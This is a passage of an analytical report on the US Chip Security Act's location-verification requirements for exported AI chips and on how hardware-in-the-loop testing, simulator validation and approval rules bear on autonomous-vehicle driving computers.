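Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sold abroad, so that officials could verify whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a site inspection, a company's attestation, or a check based on signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which to accept.

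Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version mentions "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, because a smuggler like the one in CNAS's account could easily prepare for a scheduled audit.

The March version sets these deadlines:

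- Within one year of enactment, Commerce must require a mechanism that is already feasible. It must also issue a rule on reporting tampering and chips whose whereabouts a check cannot confirm.
- Within two years, it must finish assessing stronger mechanisms.
- Within two years of finishing that assessment, it may require them.

The first deadline was originally 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows it extended to one year, and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline. If the bill becomes law this month, basic checks would be due by December 2027, but stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. NVIDIA would probably release several generations of GPU by then.

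The Chip Security Act is now part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other export-control bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the act among its contents. As of 9 December the defence bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

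### How delay limits distance

The signal-based option relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, but here it also times the reply. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

because the message has to go there and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A cautious verifier uses the higher figure, in case part of the route is a radio link.

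Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds from a GPU that should be in southern Malaysia. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so the GPU is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the GPU is not in China. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, or 20 through fibre.

A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the GPU could be 4,500 km away, roughly as far as Beijing, or in Malaysia behind a congested network. Congestion only adds delay, so the verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. The owner can also add delay, but cannot remove the delay caused by distance.

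Signing takes time too. If the chip needs 3 milliseconds to sign, the calculated distance limit is 450 km too high. The verifier could subtract those 3 milliseconds, but if the owner found a way to sign faster, the chip would then appear closer than it was.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that such checks are harder to fake than GPS and, although much less precise, are still precise enough for export controls. The physics is sound. The weak point is the key, because the server measures the distance to whatever device holds it. An owner who extracted a GPU's key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with processors, could leave a small computer with the key in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. Extracting a key for every smuggled chip would be laborious, but if many chips shared a key, one extraction would be enough for all of them.

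### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public comparison of location checks is a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It compares physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and the delay-based method above. The researchers judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner.

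Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria. A company's unsupported attestation would probably not qualify.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect for its cost. Physical inspections did not outperform delay-based checks in any scenario. This is a strong result, but every scenario uses the same model. Running so many shows that the ranking does not depend on particular inputs, but it does not test whether the model is right. The true number of smuggled chips is also unknown. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg because investigators see only the part above the surface.

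Feldgoise expects that BIS would get leads about chips that are not where they should be, and that smugglers would have to spend money to defeat the checks. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. Feldgoise also says that delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. Combining the two makes sense because a slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit but does not prove that anyone moved the chip.

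### Sponsors and industry

Supporters mainly argue that BIS cannot keep up. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites reporting that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China in three months. Some companies also support the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location checks, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

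The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes the bill. It has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and says rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Foreign customers who worry about back doors might well prefer a supplier whose chips never report to a server that the US government trusts.

The claim about feasibility has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures, Newsroom America reported. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported on 1 December 2026 that NVIDIA would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location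 of its products for BIS audits. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that exporters could adopt within about a year. None of this shows that the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location function would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. Any code that answers messages from outside adds some risk. The risk should be small if the function only signs a number and returns it, since data-centre GPUs already do something similar for attestation. It would be larger if the function could also change how the chip runs.

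CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Foster already plans a bill under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect.

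A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A delay measurement would be the same in both cases. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but not against using location to find smuggled hardware.

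### When a declaration is enough

The US connected-vehicle rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, relies on declarations from companies. It bans certain software and parts from companies with ties to China or Russia, with the software ban starting in model year 2027 and the hardware ban in model year 2030. Importers and carmakers must submit a declaration of conformity and keep supporting records for ten years. BIS first proposed requiring bills of materials as well, but dropped the idea after industry objected. The hardware ban covers the parts that connect a car to outside networks, so it may not cover the AI processor that steers the car. The defence bill would also write a ban on Chinese vehicles into law, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

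| Law or rule | What satisfies it | Demand for technical evidence about each chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 5949, as proposed | Reasonable inquiry and suppliers' certificates | Low, unless large contractors ask for more |
| Foundry due-diligence rule | A trusted designer, or an attested transistor count | Moderate, because inspectors can check the count |
| Customs origin | Declaration and commercial documents | Low, except in a dispute |
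| Connected-vehicle rule | Declaration of conformity and stored records | Low |
| Chip Security Act | Whatever Commerce accepts | High for signal-based checks, low for attestations |

Declarations take little effort, and they work reasonably well when the supplier knows the answer and has something to lose by lying, as a large carmaker does. They are less reliable when they come from a shell company that exists to resell GPUs, which is why the case for technical evidence is strongest for location.

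Even the Chip Security Act might not create much demand for it, because Commerce could accept a company's own statement of where its chips are. The law would then require little more than Section 5949 does. If Commerce instead adopted CSET's criteria, chipmakers would have to give each exported GPU a protected key and keep a register linking that key to the approved site. The same key could sign the chip's manufacturing record, so the Act, though aimed at smuggling, might do more to establish provenance than the laws on where chips are made.

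## How hardware-in-the-loop simulation works

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects a car's driving computer to a simulated car, so engineers can test whether it will brake in time without risking a real one. The computer's commands steer and brake the simulated car, and the car's movements determine the input the computer receives next. A recorded video can't replace this loop because the video doesn't change in response to the computer's commands.

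### One trip around the loop

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a fairly simple test bench with an estimated hardware cost of under $5,000. A workstation runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An Ethernet cable connects the workstation to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, which runs the driving software. The Jetson receives several camera streams at 10 frames a second and sends back 100 control commands a second.

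The steps below include a radar, which many cars have but their bench lacks. Suppose the simulated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 m behind a van, when the van brakes.

1. The simulator calculates where both vehicles are, draws the view from each camera and sends the images in the real cameras' format.
2. A second device picks up the real radar's signal and returns a delayed copy as a false echo. For a van 60 m away the delay is 0.4 microseconds, the time a radio wave takes to travel 120 m. The device also raises the echo's frequency slightly, because the gap is closing.
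3. The driving computer finds the van in the images and radar data, plans a response and sends a brake command.
4. The *plant model*, which is the simulated car, calculates how the brakes and tyres respond. If they slow the car by 6 m/s², its speed falls from 30 to 29.94 m/s in the next 10 milliseconds.
5. The simulator moves both vehicles to their new positions and starts again.

Engineers can also skip the radar's antenna and send ready-made measurements straight to the driving computer. This is cheaper, but it leaves the radar untested.

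*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a larger version of this loop that NVIDIA built from two servers. One simulated the car and its sensors, and the other contained the actual car computer with its complete, unmodified software. Unmodified software matters for assurance because a test of a laboratory version is weak evidence about the version that will drive the car.

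### What is real at each stage

Hardware-in-the-loop testing usually comes late in development, after cheaper tests have removed the simpler mistakes. The first four rows of the table follow the definitions in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025).

| Stage | Driving software | Computer | Vehicle and surroundings | Problems it can newly reveal |
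| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-in-the-loop | A mathematical model of it | Desktop | Simulated | A faulty control method |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real code | Desktop | Simulated | Coding mistakes |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Real code, compiled for the target chip | Target processor | Simulated | Differences in compiling and arithmetic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real code with its drivers and operating system | Complete driving computer | Simulated in real time | Late responses and faulty connections |
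| Vehicle-in-the-loop | As above | As above, in a real vehicle | Real vehicle, with partly or fully simulated surroundings | Faults in the real motor, brakes or steering |

Engineers can reuse the same test cases from one stage to the next. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes doing this for aviation software by replacing the software connection with a hardware interface. If a case passes with the model and fails with the real computer, the cause is probably in the computer, its code or the test bench.

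Early testing can speed up later stages. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes running spacecraft navigation software on two small ARM processors while a laptop simulated the mission. Once the team wrote the program that connected them, the test worked the same day.

For the vehicle-in-the-loop tests in *From Code to Road* (2026), engineers took the wheels off a car and connected its drivetrain to a dynamometer, a machine that resists the motor and measures its torque. Either the car's camera filmed a projected road, or the CARLA simulator sent virtual sensor data straight to the computer. The dynamometer's measurements controlled how a digital copy of the car moved in CARLA.

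People use labels like "hardware-in-the-loop" loosely. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) uses it for a setup in which a PC simulates a robot while a Jetson chooses the robot's actions over a web connection. The researchers did not record the connection's speed or a fixed action rate. The test could show whether the Jetson chooses good actions, but it is poor evidence that a real robot would get them in time.

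*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into six parts: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the vehicle's physical response, and the driving computer. Each part can be real, simulated or a mixture. A certificate should specify which for all six, because "HIL-tested" alone could describe very different tests.

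### Keeping time

A real-time simulator divides time into equal slots and must finish each step within its slot. If the slots are 1 millisecond long, a simulator whose steps average 0.8 milliseconds will still be late about once a second if one step in a thousand takes 3 milliseconds.

A simulator that finishes early is easy to handle. In an example from *Virtual Communication Stack* (2020), a simulator takes 3 milliseconds to calculate an event that is due at 10 milliseconds, and a controller holds the result until then.

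A simulator that finishes its steps late can make the chip look faster than it is. Suppose the simulator takes 2 milliseconds to compute each 1-millisecond step, so the simulation runs at half speed. A driving computer that needs 100 milliseconds to react then responds after only 50 milliseconds of simulated time. At 30 m/s, the simulated car travels 1.5 m before the computer reacts, while a real one would travel 3 m. A bench report should therefore include the number of late steps and the longest overrun.

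The time limit also restricts how detailed the plant model can be. Developers of a rocket's upper stage kept a detailed model of one phenomenon for slower simulations and a coarse one for the real-time loop, according to *Model Based Desgin Environment for Launcher Upper Stage GNC Development* (2018).

Even a bench that never misses a slot adds some delay, because drawing images and sending data take time. Some simulators also have a built-in delay. *Development of a Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed for Laboratory Performance Verification* (2023) describes a bench for heating and cooling equipment where the simulation always used the measurement from the previous step.

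The simplest effect of delay is extra distance. At 30 m/s, a delay of 50 milliseconds adds

30 m/s × 0.05 s = 1.5 m

before the car responds. Delay can also make steering unstable. Suppose a car is swaying slightly from side to side in its lane and the controller is steering to stop it. If the sway has an angular frequency *ω* and the correction arrives late by a time *τ*, the correction lags behind the sway by an angle

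*φ* = *ωτ*

A 5-millisecond delay at 10 radians per second (about 1.6 sways a second) gives a lag of 0.05 radians, or about 2.9 degrees. A 50-millisecond delay gives about 29 degrees.

The controller has to straighten the wheels before the car reaches the middle of the lane. If its information is old, it straightens them too late and the car overshoots, then does the same on the other side. A system's *phase margin* is the extra lag it can take before the swings stop dying out. With a margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) at 10 radians per second, the system can tolerate about 79 milliseconds of delay. If the real car's computer and steering add 60 milliseconds, the car is stable. A test bench that adds another 25 would bring the total to 85, and with the same controller the simulated car would swing ever wider.

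The German Aerospace Center had this problem with a test bench for satellite docking. *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (Zebenay, Boge and colleagues, 2013) describes how a robot arm pushed a docking probe against a metal sheet. A sensor measured the force, a computer calculated how two satellites would move in response, and the arm made that movement 16 milliseconds later.

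They treated the contact as a spring of stiffness *k* with damping *b*. Without delay, any positive amount of damping makes the bouncing die out. With delay, the force is out of step with the motion and can add energy to each bounce. For light damping, the bench becomes unstable at a delay of roughly

*h* = *b* / *k*

With *k* = 1,000 N/m and *b* = 50 N·s/m, the limit is about 50 milliseconds (their full formula gives 49.3 for a combined mass term of 60 kg). With *b* = 10 N·s/m, the limit is only 10 milliseconds, so the arm's 16-millisecond delay would make a stable docking look unstable. Zebenay and colleagues solved this by adding virtual damping in the software. In their tests, the instability appeared very close to the predicted damping.

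Engineers can also compensate for delay by predicting a signal slightly ahead, one of several methods in *Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Approaches for Integrating Renewable Energy Sources* (2017). Prediction works well for smooth motion but less well for sudden changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Engineers should compensate only for delay that the bench adds, because the driving computer's own delay will also occur in the real car.

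Unnoticed delay in the test bench could make a good computer fail. In the simulated driving tests in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars completed at least 91% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most about 8% with 200, so an extra 100 milliseconds from the bench could change the result. Variation in the delay matters too. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that a driving model scored clearly lower when its processing time varied than when it ran at a fixed rate with the same number of frames per second.

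### Development hardware and the target chip

AI models are less predictable than conventional control code, which often behaves almost identically on a desktop and on its target processor. For the rocket's upper stage, the desktop and processor results differed by only about 10⁻¹⁴.

Developers often shrink a model by storing its numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so if it represents distances from 0 to 100 m, neighbouring values are about 0.4 m apart. According to *Quant-Trim in Practice* (2025), some specialised chips also need the range of values in advance, which developers estimate from sample data. An unusual scene could produce values outside that range.

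*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) ran identical files of robot-control models on three NVIDIA chips: the H100 and L4, which are for data centres, and the Jetson AGX Thor, which is for robots. Overall success rates were similar, but attempts at the same task had different outcomes on different chips in 1–10% of cases. Speed varied more. Compared with the 16-bit version on the same chip, 4-bit versions were up to 14% faster on the L4 but took up to 1.9 times as long on the Thor. A developer who chose a 4-bit version after testing it on an L4 could therefore make a robot that uses a Thor slower.

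Bukhari and colleagues also found a rare crash in one compressed model. A single camera frame pushed an internal value above 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and the program stopped. Comparing the compressed model's outputs with the original model's on stored frames had not revealed the problem.

The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, can also change the results. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), developers had to rebuild their model for each type of chip, and its outputs shifted by up to about 0.001, which is probably harmless. But when they requested 4-bit arithmetic on the Thor, the software produced 16-bit arithmetic without warning.

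*Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a bigger change, with one model losing 3.24 percentage points of accuracy on a Jetson. The researchers attribute the loss to a mismatch in how two programs resample images, since their other models lost less than 0.4 points at the same precision. *Physics at the Edge* (2026) reports that some of the differences on a Google Edge TPU couldn't be traced because the compiler is proprietary. A laboratory that certifies a driving computer may therefore need access to the compiler as well as the chip.

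Heat can slow a chip long after a test begins. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, put a Jetson AGX Orin in a 48 °C chamber and ran a language model on it continuously. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6 °C and began to slow its GPU, which a ten-minute test would have missed. Later in the run, the wait for the model's first word rose to 2.4 times its normal length. But cooling and workload make a large difference. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson stayed at or below 65 °C, while a Raspberry Pi became about 24% slower.

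Programs that share memory can also slow each other down. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, tested this on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose main processor and GPU use the same memory. Robot tasks such as mapping nearby obstacles took 1.7–2.5 times as long when a language model was running on the GPU. On an H200 server, where the GPU has its own memory, the language model had no effect on them. With shared memory, a 30-millisecond task could take 75 milliseconds, and some of these tasks have deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds.

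In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed five driving models on a laboratory workstation and again in a full-size van with the same model of GPU. The table gives the median time each driving model took to produce a plan, in milliseconds.

| Driving model | Laboratory | Van, no other programs on the GPU | Van, all usual programs | Van, display tools closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
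| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 1,133 | 976 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 1,334 | 741 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 980 | 598 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 2,657 | 1,207 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 4,531 | 2,014 |

All five models met the researchers' 1.2-second deadline in the laboratory, but three missed it with the van's usual programs running. Most of the slowdown came from the display tools, which only let people watch the system. On fixed test inputs, the models produced the same outputs in the van as in the laboratory, so checking outputs alone would not have revealed the missed deadlines.

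Timing the model alone also left out part of the delay. DriveVA took 1.52 seconds from the camera's exposure to a finished plan, because the van's software also had to prepare the image and pass on the result. That is 0.57 seconds longer than the laboratory figure. At 25 mph, the highest speed limit on the test roads, the van would travel more than 6 m in those extra 0.57 seconds. A commercial car would need much faster models than these research ones, but the same lesson about testing should apply. A bench should contain the complete driving computer with every program it normally runs, and a test should last until the computer's temperature stops rising.

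### Introducing faults

Engineers can also inject faults on a test bench to see how the system responds when something breaks. These faults are usually meant to imitate accidents, unlike the ones red teams inject to defeat a chip's protections.

Yuan and Kurdahi delay camera frames, and a frame that arrives too late for the driving software to use counts as lost. They imitate a loose camera by changing the position and angle that the software assumes for it. They also flip chosen bits while the driving software runs, using the programs LLFI for the main processor and NVBitFI for the GPU. On other benches, engineers disconnect a wire or weaken the simulated brakes. They can repeat each fault at exactly the same moment in every run, which is hard to do on a road.

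The driving situation has to suit the fault, since a lost frame on an empty, straight road may do no harm. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing tests for one type of fault takes 12 hours by hand. They trained a language model to write the tests in 10 minutes. For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, this would cut the total time from 440 hours to about 203, nearly all of it spent on the runs themselves. Each run takes 12 minutes, including setup, and can't be sped up because the real computer has to operate in real time. A laboratory would therefore need more benches to finish sooner.

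The automatically written tests understated the danger somewhat compared with the handmade ones. With 10% of camera frames missing, the simulated car completed 62% of overtaking runs in the automatic tests and 55% in the handmade tests. Overtaking was the most sensitive manoeuvre in both sets.

### Checking the bench against reality

The simulator in an unrealistic bench can hide real failures, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call *false confidence*, or produce failures that would not happen on the road, which they call *false alarms*. False confidence is more dangerous for a buyer, while false alarms waste the manufacturer's time.

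To check the simulated sensors, engineers can photograph a real street, recreate it in the simulator and give both images to the driving computer. The computer should find the same objects at about the same distances in both. This is a better test than having a person judge whether the simulated image looks realistic, because a person may miss a difference that causes errors in a neural network, and a crude-looking image may have all the details the network uses.

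Small errors in the plant model can make a test misleading. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the model assumes 8 m/s² but the real brakes achieve only 7 m/s², the simulated car stops from 30 m/s in about 56 m and the real one in about 64 m. A driving computer that stops the simulated car several metres short of the van could therefore hit the van in a real car.

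Recordings from a real car let engineers find which part of a bench is wrong. They can first send the recorded steering and brake commands to the plant model and compare its motion with the real car's, then play the recorded sensor data to the driving computer and compare its commands with those it gave on the road. Neither test closes the loop, so they finally recreate the whole drive in the simulator and compare results such as stopping distance and the smallest gap to the van.

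Zebenay and colleagues made this last kind of comparison, using a collision that researchers at Tohoku University had recorded on an air-floating testbed, which lets objects glide with very little friction. The docking bench reproduced the result. This is good evidence that the bench is accurate for motion along one line, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for a real docking, where satellites can also turn and tilt.

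Some simulators give different results when engineers repeat an identical test. Engineers should measure this variation first, or they might mistake it for a difference between the bench and the road. They should also set the acceptable error in advance and hold back some recordings when adjusting the models. Otherwise, they could adjust the bench until it matched one set of drives and learn little about how well it would match others.

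Thorough checks seem to be uncommon. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy and vehicle motion or safety outcomes. A bench report for an assurance standard should include at least one measure for the sensors, one for the vehicle's motion and one for the final outcome. It should also state the conditions in which engineers made the recordings, because a bench that matches real drives on dry roads could still be very inaccurate for snow.

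## What hardware-in-the-loop tests can show before deployment

Manufacturers want regulators to count bench results towards a vehicle's approval. Current rules allow this only alongside track and road tests, and they leave much of the judgement about a bench's accuracy to whoever reviews the evidence.

### Approval rules for automated vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, covers harm from malfunctions such as a failed memory cell or a coding mistake. It lists hardware-in-the-loop benches as suitable for testing finished software, and it recommends injecting faults. Engineers who test on anything other than the target hardware must analyse the differences and plan further tests to cover them. They must also consider whether an error in a software tool, such as a simulator, could hide a fault in the car. But the standard has no test of whether simulated camera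 images are realistic enough for a neural network.

A neural network can also make a dangerous mistake while running exactly as its developers intended. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from December 2024, covers this kind of error. It requires developers to argue that their test data, whether from roads or a simulator, represent the conditions the car will meet. There is no general pass mark for the simulator.

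The EU's rules are more specific about simulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles on a fixed route. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If the evidence includes simulation, assessors consider what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's intended operating conditions.

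On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed the global technical regulation. Each country can then write the regulation into its own law. A parallel rule, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale.

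The global regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests in a documented safety case and to keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", UN News (2026) reports. Two weeks before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) listed an amendment that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A reviewer could then reject results for conditions outside that scope.

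The draft regulation relied on the manufacturer's overall safety argument rather than explicit performance metrics, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This is understandable for a technology that changes quickly, but it makes bench reports hard to compare. One carmaker might accept a 2% error in simulated stopping distance and another 10%. An assurance standard should require both to publish the limit they used.

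All these rules apply to a vehicle or its driving system. A chipmaker can contribute bench results to a carmaker's safety case, but no regulator will approve a chip by itself as safe for driving. The results also hold only for the software, compiler and cooling used in the test, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Drones and aircraft

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that aviation authorities accept. Because some errors appear only on the target computer, developers must run selected tests on it, often using a hardware-in-the-loop bench. They may also have to qualify a tool if it replaces a check that a person would otherwise make and nobody verifies its output.

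The US Federal Aviation Administration relies mainly on real flights to certify some delivery drones. Its criteria for Matternet's M2, which it certified in 2022, required a series of flights without any failure that caused a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. The company had to report every flight a drone made after entering the programme, including unsuccessful ones. European authorities accept simulation as evidence for some medium-risk drone operations, provided the operator can justify the simulated environment.

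In 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied 228 past bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, and concluded that most would have shown up in fairly simple software simulations. However, people had already found and fixed these bugs, so the study can't show how many others a simulator would miss.

### Where simulated and real tests disagreed

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four ways of running the same indoor tests on a small model car. The first used the real car, and the second simulated everything. In the third, the real car moved while its driving software received simulated sensor data. The fourth, called mixed reality, added virtual objects to the car's real sensor data.

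The tests covered two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane.

| Driving system and track | Real driving | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
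| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

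On the track with a bend, the camera system failed in simulation but drove perfectly in reality, while the depth-sensor system passed in simulation but failed half its real runs. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. Its earlier failures therefore came from sensing, which the simulation had made too easy.

In the fully simulated acceleration tests, the car travelled about 30% too far. Using a real car with simulated sensors corrected most of the errors in how the car moved, but it reproduced only two of the depth-sensor system's four real failures, and those two happened in different places.

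The samples are small. If the camera system were equally likely to fail in real driving and in simulation, all five failures in its ten runs on the bend would occur in simulation about 0.4% of the time, so that disagreement is convincing. The equivalent figures are about 4% for the depth-sensor system and 5% for the camera in the unfamiliar room. The driving software ran on a workstation in every test, so the study provides no evidence about the car's own computer. In Huang and colleagues' van trial, by contrast, the outputs were correct but arrived too late.

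Tests with a full-size car also found simulation errors in both directions. In 2020 a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated encounters between a self-driving car and pedestrians, then repeated some of them on a test track. The car behaved safely in 93.3% of the track runs that the simulation had predicted would be safe, but unsafely in only 62.5% of those it had predicted would be unsafe. The number of track runs was again small.

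These comparisons suggest that simulation is good for finding problems to check on a track, but that a clean record in simulation is weak evidence of safety until someone has compared the simulator with reality for that system. Mixed reality looks promising because it keeps the real sensors, but a test of one model car indoors is not enough evidence to justify an approval rule.

### How many successful runs are enough

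Even a perfectly realistic bench can support only a limited claim. The formula for sampling altered chips applies here too, with runs in place of chips. If a driving computer completes *n* independent, randomly chosen runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

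*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. At 12 minutes a run, as on Yuan and Kurdahi's bench, this takes 6,000 hours, or 250 days of continuous testing on one bench and ten days on 25. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and a significant software change may mean starting again.

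Hardware-in-the-loop tests cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. ISO 26262's strictest target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and demonstrating this would take 300 million hours of testing without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on individual components. Road testing would also take too long. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show that it was no worse. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues also puts the distance at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

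The formula requires the runs to be independent. If engineers run each of 300 situations 100 times, they have 30,000 runs. But if the bench gives the same result every time a situation is repeated, only 300 of those runs count, and the bound is 1 in 100. Small random changes to the weather or traffic help only if they could change the outcome.

The runs also have to represent real use. Suppose 1% of driving situations involve heavy rain, and the car fails in one in 20 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000. If the engineers never simulate rain, the car could still pass all 30,000 runs, and they would report a rate below 1 in 10,000. The reported bound would also be too low if the bench missed real failures. If only half of them would show up on the bench, the true bound is twice as high, and in the worst cases in the table above, the simulation showed none.

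Engineers can learn more from each run by choosing scenarios deliberately. They might run 3,000 of the 30,000 tests in heavy rain, even though it makes up only 1% of real driving. If all 3,000 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate in heavy rain is 1 in 1,000, so heavy rain adds at most about 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. Engineers can add up such figures to get a fair estimate only if they know how common each condition is on real roads.

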